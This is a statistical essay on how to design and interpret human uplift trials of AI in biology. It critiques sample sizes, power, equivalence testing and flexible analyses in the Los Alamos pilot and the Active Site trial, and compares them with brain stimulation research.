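Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies with researchers in 2025. The studies ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and three had more than 1,000. A sample of 110 is large for brain stimulation research, but it does not give much power to detect moderate effects.

Suppose a study with the median number of participants puts 55 people in each group, and 20% of the control group can do the task. If AI raises the success rate to 40%, the study has about 63% power. If AI raises it to 30%, a risk ratio of 1.5, power falls to about 23%. In that case, the observed gap must reach about 16 percentage points to be significant, and the significant gaps average about 21 points, about twice the true gap of 10. A reader would conclude that AI doubled the success rate, when the true increase was 50%. Detecting the smaller effect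 with 80% power takes about 293 people per group.

Studies of dangerous tasks are often much smaller, because suitable participants are scarce and each works for days. In a 2025 trial by Anthropic, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Both groups had basic internet resources, and one also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that each group had eight to ten members. With nine per group, the average scores must differ by about one standard deviation to be statistically significant, and the true effect must be about 1.4 standard deviations for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

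Some risk assessments depend on even fewer people. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of Anthropic's assessment of that model's chemical and biological risks, concludes that the expert evaluations may have involved fewer than ten people, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. In these evaluations, experts assessed the model rather than being compared in groups, but the weakness is the same because one unusual expert could change the result.

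### The Los Alamos pilot

The smallest published laboratory trial was too small to establish much about uplift. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory biology. They randomly assigned five to use OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five to use only non-AI resources on the internet.

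Everyone received the same equipment, materials and three-day task, which was to genetically engineer bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin, a common procedure. The researchers chose it because it resembles work that could be useful to a malicious actor but is safe for beginners. Each day's work depended on success the day before. Participants worked separately under observation and could make two attempts. When they were stuck, an expert gave them brief help, such as suggesting another prompt. At the end, a chemical analysis showed whether the bacteria had made the product.

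On the first day, all five people in the ChatGPT group succeeded, as did four of the five controls. On the second day, three people in the ChatGPT group succeeded, compared with one control. Everyone who reached the third day completed it. The risk ratios below use the method from the invented trial of 100 people, but that method is only a rough guide with groups of five.

| | ChatGPT and internet | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
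|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3.0 (0.45 to 19.9) |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.3 (0.58 to 3.1) |
| Analysis confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.5 (0.41 to 5.5) |

According to the paper's text, there was one extra success when the controls tried again, but the participant table lists two, which is consistent with the stated total of three.

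The largest difference, three people finishing in the ChatGPT group against one in the other, could easily be due to chance. If ChatGPT had no effect and four of the ten people were going to finish anyway, random assignment would put at least three of those four in the ChatGPT group 26% of the time. On the other two outcomes, the groups differ by one person.

The trial had little chance of producing a significant result. With five people per group, Fisher's exact test, the standard test for such small numbers, requires at least four more successes in one group than in the other. If ChatGPT really tripled the success rate, from 20% to 60%, a trial of this size would reach significance about 14% of the time, and the observed gap in those cases would be at least 80 percentage points instead of the true 40. Detecting this effect with good power would require 23 to 28 people per group, depending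 on the test.

Romero-Severson and colleagues called their study a pilot, said that it lacked the power to yield significant results, and described the results as consistent with uplift. Others have been less careful. In July 2025, five months before the paper appeared, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), a newsletter article from the laboratory, Los Alamos National Laboratory, said that the findings showed "ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors". *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), an otherwise sensible commentary, acknowledges the lack of power but still calls the direction of the first-attempt result "suggestive". Chance would produce such a split in a quarter of trials, so it is very weak evidence.

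Even a study of ten people can still be a good way to find common difficulties. A problem that affects half of all users will turn up at least once among five people 97% of the time. While developing the study, the Los Alamos team found that a version of ChatGPT with video and voice kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. ChatGPT o1 seemed to fix this, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down. The pilot also showed that the task was too easy to measure uplift well, since most controls eventually finished it, although help from experts makes their success rate hard to interpret.

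Romero-Severson and colleagues drew a more radical conclusion from this experience. They argue that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much and success is too hard to measure. They recommend instead that researchers record in detail how AI changes what people do, including their mistakes at each stage. They add that regulators and designers do not currently need a single go-or-no-go answer. But AI developers do tie safeguards to capability thresholds, and detailed observation cannot measure how much more often people succeed with AI. Because people vary so much, researchers should recruit more participants to measure that difference.

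Their rule of thumb for sample size is also hard to defend. They suggest a treatment group about as large as the inverse of the probability that a malicious actor would give up after a failed attempt. If that probability is 1%, the group should have at least 100 people. They reason that researchers want to detect successes that occur about 1% of the time. But the chance of giving up is a different quantity from the chance of succeeding. Even if both were 1%, a group of 100 would contain at least one success only 63% of the time, and researchers would still need a control group to know whether AI had caused it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a later laboratory trial with 153 participants, took the conventional approach and named a primary outcome in advance.

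### Responders and AI-literate novices

When a study finds no effect on average, researchers often look for people who did benefit. The stimulation literature calls them "responders", and in uplift research they may be novices who are good at using AI. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that complete beginners might show little uplift because they don't know how to use the tool, and might do much better after six months of learning. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that uplift may depend on how much people already know, and that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. These ideas are reasonable, but testing them takes far more people than measuring the average effect.

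Suppose half the participants are AI-literate. To find out whether uplift depends on literacy, researchers must estimate the uplift in each half and subtract one estimate from the other. Each estimate uses half the sample, so its variance (the square of its standard error) is twice that of the overall estimate. Subtracting the estimates adds their variances, so the difference has four times the variance of the overall estimate and twice the standard error. Detecting a difference between subgroups as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many people as detecting the average effect. If the difference is half as large, it takes 16 times as many.

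Detecting an average effect of 0.3 with 80% power takes about 350 people in total. Showing that the effect is 0.3 larger for AI-literate people takes about 1,400, or four times as many. Showing that it is 0.15 larger takes about 5,600, more than any of the 16 studies had. These numbers are higher if the subgroups are unequal. If only 20% of participants are AI-literate, detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes 6.25 times as many people as detecting the average effect itself.

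Researchers need fewer participants if AI helps one subgroup and harms the other, because the difference between them is then larger than either effect. London and Slagter reported a reversal of this kind, in which stimulation seemed to affect people in opposite directions. But such reversals need strong evidence of their own, and more complicated claims are harder to retest. Chmiel and colleagues report that sex differences in the response to tDCS were often clearest during demanding tasks or late in learning. To test whether a sex difference is larger in hard tasks than in easy ones, with different people doing each, researchers must split the sample again, which multiplies the required number of participants by another four. Chmiel and colleagues do ask for adequately powered analyses.

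Labelling individuals as responders is even less reliable. Scores vary between sessions for many reasons, so even if stimulation does nothing, about half of the participants will do better in the real session than in the sham one. Researchers can identify true responders only by testing each person several times under each condition and checking whether the benefit recurs.

Paskov and colleagues list several ways to handle differences in AI literacy, including measuring it at recruitment, training everyone beforehand and balancing it across groups during random assignment. These steps make the main comparison fairer or more precise, but a subgroup comparison still needs more people. A team that has 110 places and is particularly interested in AI-literate novices would do better to recruit only them.

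### When the effect is large

Brain stimulation researchers were mostly looking for subtle effects. *Statistical Rigor and the Perils of Chance* suggests that neuroscience as a whole has already found many of its large, easily seen effects and is probably now pursuing smaller ones. AI is new, and it can supply knowledge that a novice lacks altogether, so its effects could be large. Studies have already found large effects on some computer-based biology tasks. If the effect being studied is large, a few dozen participants, or even fewer, might be enough to detect it.

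A small trial can be enough when the true effect is large compared with the variation between people. If AI raised the success rate from 10% to 90%, a trial with ten people per group would reach significance about 96% of the time, and one with five per group about 74% of the time. A very small trial can also be enough if researchers know from other evidence that unaided people almost never succeed. If the true success rate without AI were 1%, the chance of three or more of five novices succeeding by luck would be about 1 in 100,000. The Los Alamos team wanted a task like this, which almost no control participant could finish.

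Both arguments rely on knowledge from outside the trial. The trial's own estimate cannot replace that knowledge, because a small study reaches significance only when its estimate is large, whether or not the true effect is. In the example with 20 people per group, the significant estimates average 0.79 when the true effect is 0.3. Altoè and colleagues describe the mistake of reasoning that an effect must be strong if it showed up even in a small, noisy study. Loken and Gelman named this the "what does not kill statistical significance makes it stronger" fallacy. In one of Altoè and colleagues' examples, with a true effect of 0.2 and 33 people per group, the significant results overstate the effect about threefold.

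An estimate of 0.8 from two groups of 20 modestly supports a large effect, since it is about 3.5 times as likely if the true effect is 0.8 as if it is 0.3. A reader with good reason to think large effects are rare should still consider the smaller one more likely. If many laboratories run the same experiment and only the significant results become public, even that support disappears, because estimates close to 0.8 make up a slightly larger share of significant results when the true effect is 0.3 than when it is 0.8.

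## What a result of no significant effect shows

Small trials can also mislead readers when they find no significant effect, because researchers may report the result as evidence that the effect does not exist even when the data fit a large effect equally well.

Suppose two trials each find a 10% success rate both with and without AI. One has 50 people per group and the other has 1,000. Both give a risk ratio of 1.0 and a p-value of 1. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.31 to 3.24 in the small trial and from 0.77 to 1.30 in the large one. Researchers who ran the small trial can say only that they detected no effect, since their data are compatible with AI tripling the success rate. Those who ran the large trial can say that any relative increase is probably smaller than about 30%.

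### Equivalence tests

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that the effect is zero. An equivalence test, like the one Reteig and colleagues used in their study of the attentional blink, starts from the assumption that the effect is at least as large as a chosen margin. If the data would be surprising under that assumption, researchers can conclude that the effect is smaller than the margin.

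Call the estimated difference d, its standard error s and the margin m. The usual test has two parts:

(d − m) / s must be below −1.645, which rules out a benefit of m or more;

(d + m) / s must be above 1.645, which rules out a harm of m or more.

Each part has a 5% error rate. Both conditions hold exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m and m.

In the German depression trial DepressionDC, for example, the 95% interval for the benefit of tDCS ran from −2.4 to 2.9 points on a 60-point scale. The midpoint is 0.25, and dividing the width of the interval by 2 × 1.96 gives a standard error of 1.35. With a margin of 3 points, the two calculations give −2.04 and 2.41, so the trial rules out an average benefit or harm of that size. With a margin of 2 points, the calculation for benefit gives −1.30, so the trial does not rule out a benefit of 2 points. Whether it shows that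 tDCS is useless for such patients therefore depends on whether 2 points would matter to them.

The margin should be the smallest effect of interest, the smallest uplift that would change a decision. Researchers have to fix it before they see the data, because afterwards they can always find a margin just beyond the end of the interval. In misuse studies only the test for benefit matters, since nobody would restrict a model for making novices worse at laboratory work. For a risk ratio RR and a margin M, that test uses logarithms:

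z = (ln RR − ln M) / s, which must be below −1.645.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial that Active Site, a research nonprofit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June 26 to August 22, 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The laboratory held 39 four-hour sessions.

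The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. At the start these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available for the last two weeks. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. For the control group, the researchers blocked all known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the random assignment.

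Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though with low-risk materials. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and let them try as often as they liked. Assessors judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from. The preregistered primary outcome was success at all three core tasks.

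In the main analysis, which included everyone assigned to a group, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A one-sided test for whether AI helps gave a p-value of 0.76. The trial found no significant uplift, but its data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

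Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, points out that one or two lucky participants could change such a result substantially. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, the risk ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79, and the upper end of the interval would have been about 3.7.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a benefit and set no equivalence margin. Applying the test afterwards can only illustrate what such a trial could have ruled out. The logarithm of the risk ratio is −0.236, and its standard error is

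√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = 0.651.

| Margin: AI multiplies success by | z | One-sided p | Does the trial rule out an effect this large? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.99 | 0.16 | No |
| 2 | −1.43 | 0.08 | No |
| 3 | −2.05 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 5 | −2.83 | 0.002 | Yes |

The formula is only approximate with so few successes, but the method used to calculate the trial's own interval leads to the same answer, with a p-value of 0.07 for a doubling. The smallest uplift that the trial could have excluded at the 5% level is a little more than a doubling.

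### Why the estimate was so imprecise

The planners based their sample size on simulated success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At those rates, about 45 people in total would have finished, but only nine did. The precision of a risk ratio depends mainly on the number of successes, and with the expected numbers the standard error would have been 0.28 instead of 0.65.

Their assumptions about the individual tasks show where they went wrong:

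| | Expected without AI | Observed without AI | Expected with AI | Observed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

They were nearly right about how many unaided novices would grow cells, but far too optimistic about the other two tasks. They also expected AI to help most with assembling DNA, the only one of the five tasks on which the AI group did slightly worse.

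To find the number of people needed in each group, researchers can use the standard formula

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₀ and p₁ are the success rates without and with AI. The figure 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided 5% test, and 1.282 to 90% power. The planned rates give 72 people per group, close to the 75 or so that the planners chose. A doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% gives

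n = 8.57 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.066² ≈ 350.

Detecting a doubling would therefore have required about 700 people, more than four times as many as took part. The planners had also assumed roughly a doubling, but from a higher starting point, so they expected a gap of 21.6 percentage points instead of 6.6.

The researchers calculated afterwards that, given the control group's actual success rate, a trial of this size would detect a true odds ratio of 2.0 only about 36% of the time, and a true odds ratio of 3.0 about 73% of the time. (An odds ratio compares successes per failure, and is close to the risk ratio when success is rare.) These odds ratios correspond to raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12% and 17%. The trial would have missed an increase to 12% about two times in three. With five successes in the control group, the result would have been significant only if at least 13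 people in the AI group had succeeded, and with 13 the published estimate would have been an uplift of about 2.6 times.

Ruling out a doubling takes even more people than detecting one. If AI made no difference and 6.6% of each group succeeded, a study would need about 500 people per group to have a 90% chance of passing an equivalence test with a margin of 2. The number is higher because fewer people succeed when AI has no effect, which leaves less information about the ratio. Recruiting that many people would be a major effort. In an account published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, one of the senior authors puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million and says it took four people more than a year of dedicated work.

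### The pooled estimate

Because so few people finished the core tasks, the researchers later combined the data from all five tasks in a Bayesian model. Such a model starts from a rough assumption about how large the effect might be and revises it in light of the data. The result was more favourable to AI:

| What the researchers estimated | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Planned in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
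| Success at all three core tasks, from the primary analysis | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | Yes |
| Success at the core tasks, from the pooled model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 | No |
| Success at a new task of a similar kind, from the pooled model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | No |

The pooled model's intervals are credible intervals, so each contains the true value with 95% probability if the model and its starting assumptions are right. Two of the three intervals in the table end at 2.62 by coincidence, as they describe different quantities. Active Site gives general readers a range between "0.69x and 2.4x" directly after the success rates of 5% and 7%. That range matches the pooled model's interval for the core tasks, which is much narrower than the interval from the planned comparison.

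The estimate of 1.42 is weaker evidence than a planned test would have been. The researchers decided to pool the tasks after they knew how few people had finished, and they compared several statistical models before choosing one. Under a planned 5% test, a useless AI system would appear helpful in at most one trial in 20. Nobody can calculate a comparable error rate for an analysis that might have taken a different form with different data. The researchers report that their other models gave similar pooled estimates, so the choice among those models probably matters little, but those checks do not cover the decision to pool.

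The pooled model also estimates something different from the primary outcome. Much of its information comes from tasks that many people completed. Across both groups, 95 people succeeded at growing cells, while only nine completed the core sequence. The model assumes that AI's effects on the five tasks have something in common and pulls the separate estimates towards one another, but five tasks provide little information about how much those effects vary. The tasks also depended on each other, since participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce the virus. Some of the AI group's lead in virus production may therefore come from its lead in growing cells, which the model has already counted.

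Most of the evidence for a modest benefit comes from the cell-growing task, in which 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group (risk ratio 1.25, interval 0.97 to 1.62). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. This is fair evidence that AI helped somewhat with that task, but it was one of several secondary outcomes, and the researchers did not correct for multiple tests.

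*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* also reports that the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This is weaker evidence than 22 separate experiments would provide, because the same people took part throughout and anyone who reached a late step in a task had already passed the earlier ones. A small lead at the start would therefore show up again at later steps.

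This makes 1.42 a sensible guess for planning the next trial. A trial designed around that guess would need far more than 350 people per group if it used the same primary outcome.

### Why most of the novices failed

Two explanations for the result circulated after the trial. One was that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by practice and find hard to put into words, so written advice from an AI system cannot help much. The other was that the models of mid-2025 gave poor advice. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary, leans towards the first explanation and describes tacit knowledge, dexterity and familiarity with equipment as significant barriers.

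The original data on DNA assembly seemed to support it. Before any bench work, participants had to choose their materials and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and the trial team coded 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people went on to complete the task. It looked as though AI had led nearly everyone who requested materials to the right choice, and most had then failed at the bench work.

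In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research institute RAND published a reanalysis of this step, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). Many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were right, so the researchers checked the participants' laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in the last attempt. Of the 60, 27 had used a wrong combination, four had chosen the right materials but the wrong method, and only 29 had made choices that could have worked.

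Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, compared with 21% of the original 56. The 41% figure has a wide 95% interval, from about 26% to 59%, and it probably overestimates how well the others would have done with better advice. People who chose correctly may have been more careful or capable in general, and Rodriguez and colleagues say nobody can know whether the rest would have made some other mistake at the bench. If all 60 had made workable choices and succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task instead of 12.

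Some failures that looked like a lack of hand skill were therefore failures of planning, often after bad advice from the models. The trial gives another reason to doubt that manual skill was the whole obstacle, since more than half of the control group learned to grow cells within eight weeks without AI or a teacher. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision, whereas diagnosing an unfamiliar failure can take years of experience. But at most about 41% of the people who had planned correctly succeeded, so difficulties at the bench could still explain many of the failures, and the reanalysis covers only one step of one task.

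The reanalysis does not change the trial's result. Four people in the AI group and five in the control group still completed the core tasks, and the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The bad advice does not make the comparison unfair either, because a novice using those models in 2025 would have received the same advice. The 41% figure covers only the AI group, so it does not measure uplift by itself. In the control group, 14 of 76 people completed the same task without AI.

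The cause of the failures affects how much newer models could help. If dexterity had caused nearly all the failures, improving the written advice would make little difference. But developers can correct wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect that trials of more advanced models could find more uplift, which is reasonable, but the 2025 trial cannot confirm it.

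### Opposite readings of the same interval

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* concludes that AI "did not substantially increase" the completion of complex procedures. Active Site says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". The trial supports both statements if a large effect means tripling the success rate, but not if it means doubling it. The planners had hoped to detect an increase from 18.8% to 40.4%, a risk ratio of 2.15, which still lies inside the final interval.

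The result surprised many experts. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Before learning the outcome, the median respondent predicted that 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists were furthest off, with median predictions of 30% and 40%.

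Parry and colleagues conclude that AI was less useful than the respondents expected, but the evidence for this depends on whether the effect is measured as a difference or a ratio. The median predictions were a 27% success rate with AI and 12% without it. The trial rules out a gain of 15 percentage points, because its interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to 6.9 points. The predicted ratio of 2.25, however, is within the trial's interval. The clearest error was in the predicted success rate with AI, since the 95% interval for the AI group's rate reaches only about 13%. An analyst who multiplies the number of novices who could succeed unaided by a risk ratio might reasonably lower that number after this trial, but would have much less reason to change the ratio.

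The forecasters themselves reacted mildly. Three months later, 65 of them gave new estimates of the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. By then they had also seen one another's forecasts, so the trial may not account for the whole change. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they gave a median of 0.7%. The 2025 trial rules out a fivefold uplift of that kind for the models and participants it tested, so it was informative for someone who would act only on an uplift that large.

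The senior author, writing more cautiously for METR, thinks the result shows that the risk was lower than most experts had inferred from AI systems' scores on biology tests, but warns that such trials may underestimate what AI can do outside them. Many participants were slow to learn to use AI well, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. The interval accounts for chance, but only among novices like these who use AI as they did. The effect for a more skilled or persistent user could lie outside it.

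The trial paper itself treats one nonsignificant result as negative. It reports that participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, and takes this as an argument against a simple relationship between use and success. But the estimated odds ratio was 1.39 for each additional standard deviation of use, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, which is compatible with either no relationship or a strong one. Participants also chose how much to use AI, so even a precise estimate would not show what more use would have done for them.

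Repeating the trial at the same size could easily lead to the same argument. After seeing the results, the forecasters predicted that the AI group's success rate would be 7% in a 2026 repeat with newer models and 11% in 2030. If the control group stayed at 6.6% and the AI group reached 11%, a trial with about 76 people per group would have only about a 25% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting it with 90% power would take about 700 people per group.

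## Flexible outcomes and analyses

The Active Site researchers named their primary outcome in advance, so readers know which of the trial's many comparisons the conclusion should rest on. On that outcome, the AI group had four successes and the control group had five. Without the advance commitment, the researchers could have led with a result that made AI look more helpful, such as the AI group's earlier success at growing cells, its lead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps or the pooled estimate of 1.42.

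*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the choices about outcomes, exclusions and analysis that researchers can make after seeing the data. Simmons and colleagues think researchers can use this freedom without being dishonest. Several options are often defensible, and a researcher who hopes for a positive result will tend to be most convinced by the option that produces one. In about 30 psychology articles they examined, some authors discarded reaction times below 100 milliseconds as too fast, while others used cutoffs of 150, 200 or 300. Cutoffs for "too slow" ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. None of these cutoffs is wrong, so a researcher can justify any of them.

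### How choices produce false positives

Suppose a researcher runs ten independent tests of effects that do not exist. At the 5% level, each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. The chance that at least one gives a false positive is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40.

With 20 tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%, and with 50 it is 92%. The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, a p-value must be below 0.005 to count as significant, and the chance of any false positive falls to about 5%.

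Tests within one study are rarely independent, because the same people supply all the data. Someone who scores well on one outcome usually scores well on the next, so the tests tend to succeed or fail together, and the total risk is lower than the formula suggests. Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 experiments to estimate the remaining risk. The basic design had two groups of 20 people and no real effect.

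| What the researcher is free to do | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| Report either of two related outcomes, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first 20 give no significant result | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or test whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| All of the above | 60.7% |

Checking the results repeatedly produces more false positives than extending the sample once. If a researcher starts with ten people per group, tests again every time they add one more person to each group, and stops at significance or at 50 per group, the false positive rate is 22%.

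Simmons and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a real experiment in which 20 students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. After adjusting for the age of each student's father, they found that the students who heard the Beatles were almost a year and a half younger by date of birth than the others (p = 0.040). Every reported number was true, but the result has to be a false positive because a song cannot change anyone's date of birth.

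### What stimulation researchers admitted

Martin Héroux and colleagues ran two anonymous surveys asking brain stimulation researchers about their own practices and those of others in the field. *The Use and Abuse of Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation to Modulate Corticospinal Excitability* (Héroux, Taylor and Gandevia, 2015) surveyed authors who had used TMS to change the excitability of the motor cortex. *Questionable science and reproducibility in electrical brain stimulation research* later surveyed researchers who had published on tDCS and related techniques.

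| | TMS (2015) | Electrical stimulation (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 153 | 976 |
| Replied | 47 (31%) | 154 (16%) |
| Could reproduce published effects | 45% to 61%, depending on the protocol | 50% with anodal tDCS, 45% with cathodal |
| Reported outcomes selectively: knew of others | 49% | 41% |
| Reported outcomes selectively: admitted it | 11% | 14% |
| Left out experimental conditions: knew of others | 40% | 36% |
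| Left out experimental conditions: admitted it | 21% | 13% |
| Adjusted analyses to improve the results: knew of others | not listed | 43% |
| Adjusted analyses to improve the results: admitted it | not listed | 25% |

Most of the remaining respondents said they could sometimes reproduce the effects. With anodal tDCS, for instance, 35% said this and 16% said they could not reproduce them.

Some respondents also let the data influence their sample size, the practice that Simmons and colleagues simulated. In the electrical stimulation survey, 24% had at some point left open the option of collecting more data, 14% had let how the data looked guide their sample size, and 5% had stopped early because an effect had appeared.

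Papers seldom disclose these practices. Héroux and colleagues read 56 papers on theta burst stimulation, a form of TMS that delivers rapid bursts of pulses, and found that none disclosed any practice on their list. In the later audit of 100 randomly chosen papers on electrical stimulation, two did. Yet more than 90% of respondents to each survey agreed that authors should report such practices. In the same audit, 30% of the papers treated p-values between 0.05 and 0.1 as significant or as a "trend", which in effect loosens the significance threshold after the result is known.

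The survey percentages should be read with caution because most of the people invited did not reply. About 38 people admitted adjusting an analysis to improve the results. The share among everyone invited would be 4% if none of the 822 researchers who did not reply had ever done so, and 88% if all of them had. The true share is presumably well inside that range, but we cannot narrow it from the survey. Researchers who worry about bad practice may have been more likely to reply, while those with the most to hide may have ignored the invitation or given a flattering answer.

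Differences in wording also make the surveys hard to compare. In the TMS survey, 38% of respondents admitted screening participants for people who respond to stimulation, compared with 4% in the electrical stimulation survey. The two fields may differ, but the second survey asked about screening for responders *and not reporting it*, so a respondent who had screened openly could answer yes to the first question and no to the second. The figures for other people's behaviour are even harder to use, since many respondents may have had the same few colleagues in mind.

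The answers about reproducibility are also limited because respondents judged their own success, and a small study with a flexible analysis can appear to reproduce an effect that does not exist. All respondents had published in the field, so the surveys excluded anyone who had tried stimulation, failed and moved on without publishing. The surveys are good evidence that some stimulation researchers reported results selectively and adjusted their analyses without disclosing this in their papers, but they don't show what share of the published findings depends on these practices.

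### The same choices in uplift studies

Uplift researchers face most of the same choices as stimulation researchers, and some new ones. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists model specifications, prompts, data preparation and analysis among the "hidden degrees of freedom" in these trials. Published studies contain examples of the main ones.

Researchers have to decide which model to test and whether to keep it fixed. In the Active Site trial, participants gained access to each new model the three companies released, including Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. That resembles how people really use AI, but it also changed the treatment during the trial. An analyst could have looked only at the period after GPT-5 arrived.

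The scoring scheme matters as much. In a January 2024 study by OpenAI, participants who missed a preliminary step received no points for the more advanced steps in that part of the answer. In a commentary for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) points out that someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. The rule makes sense if an early mistake would ruin the real work, but giving credit for each correct step could produce a different estimate of uplift from the same answers.

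Graders may also disagree about the same plan, so a team with scores from two experts, or from an expert and an AI grader, must decide whose to use. The team must also decide what score or measurement counts as success. After their trial had ended, the Active Site researchers lowered the yield required in their virus task to a fifth of the original figure, because the supplies they had given participants made the first target unrealistic. They did this before learning who had been in which group, so they could not have chosen the new figure to favour either side, which makes the change much easier to trust than if they had made it after unblinding.

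Finally, researchers choose which participants to include in an analysis. Researchers at the RAND Corporation asked small teams to plan a biological attack, with or without a chatbot. According to Walsh, they added a group with a lot of chatbot experience partway through, after noticing that some teams were struggling with the models' safety features. The added group's average score was nearly double that of the corresponding teams. RAND's researchers took this as a sign that a team's composition matters more than access to a chatbot, which is reasonable as a suggestion based on one added group. Less careful researchers could have included those scores in the main comparison and reported a large uplift.

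Even two options for each of these five choices would allow 32 versions of the analysis. Most of them would give similar answers, so the chance of at least one false positive would be above 5% but far below the 81% expected from 32 independent tests.

Large effects are less vulnerable to flexible analysis. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a study with several models and eight sets of computer-based tasks, so there were many comparisons to choose from. But novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the logarithmic scale, that estimate is almost six standard errors from zero. Searching a thousand comparisons of models that gave no help would almost never produce a result that strong. Selecting among comparisons mostly produces p-values just under 0.05, so those results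 need the closest scrutiny.

### One task, two p-values

The Active Site trial contains a borderline result of this kind. The researchers analysed the cell-growing task twice, first with everyone they had randomly assigned and then with only the participants who had attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or finished all five tasks early. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* gives both results, and subtracting one from the other shows how the excluded people did.

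| | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with internet only | Risk ratio | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone randomly assigned | 53 of 77 (69%) | 42 of 76 (55%) | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Full attendance | 51 of 64 (80%) | 40 of 64 (63%) | 1.28 | 0.025 |
| Excluded from the second analysis | 2 of 13 | 2 of 12 | | |

The two p-values fall on opposite sides of 0.05, although the risk ratios are almost the same. In both groups, nearly everyone excluded had failed. Removing them raised both success rates and widened the gap from about 14 to 17 percentage points, which was enough to bring the p-value below 0.05.

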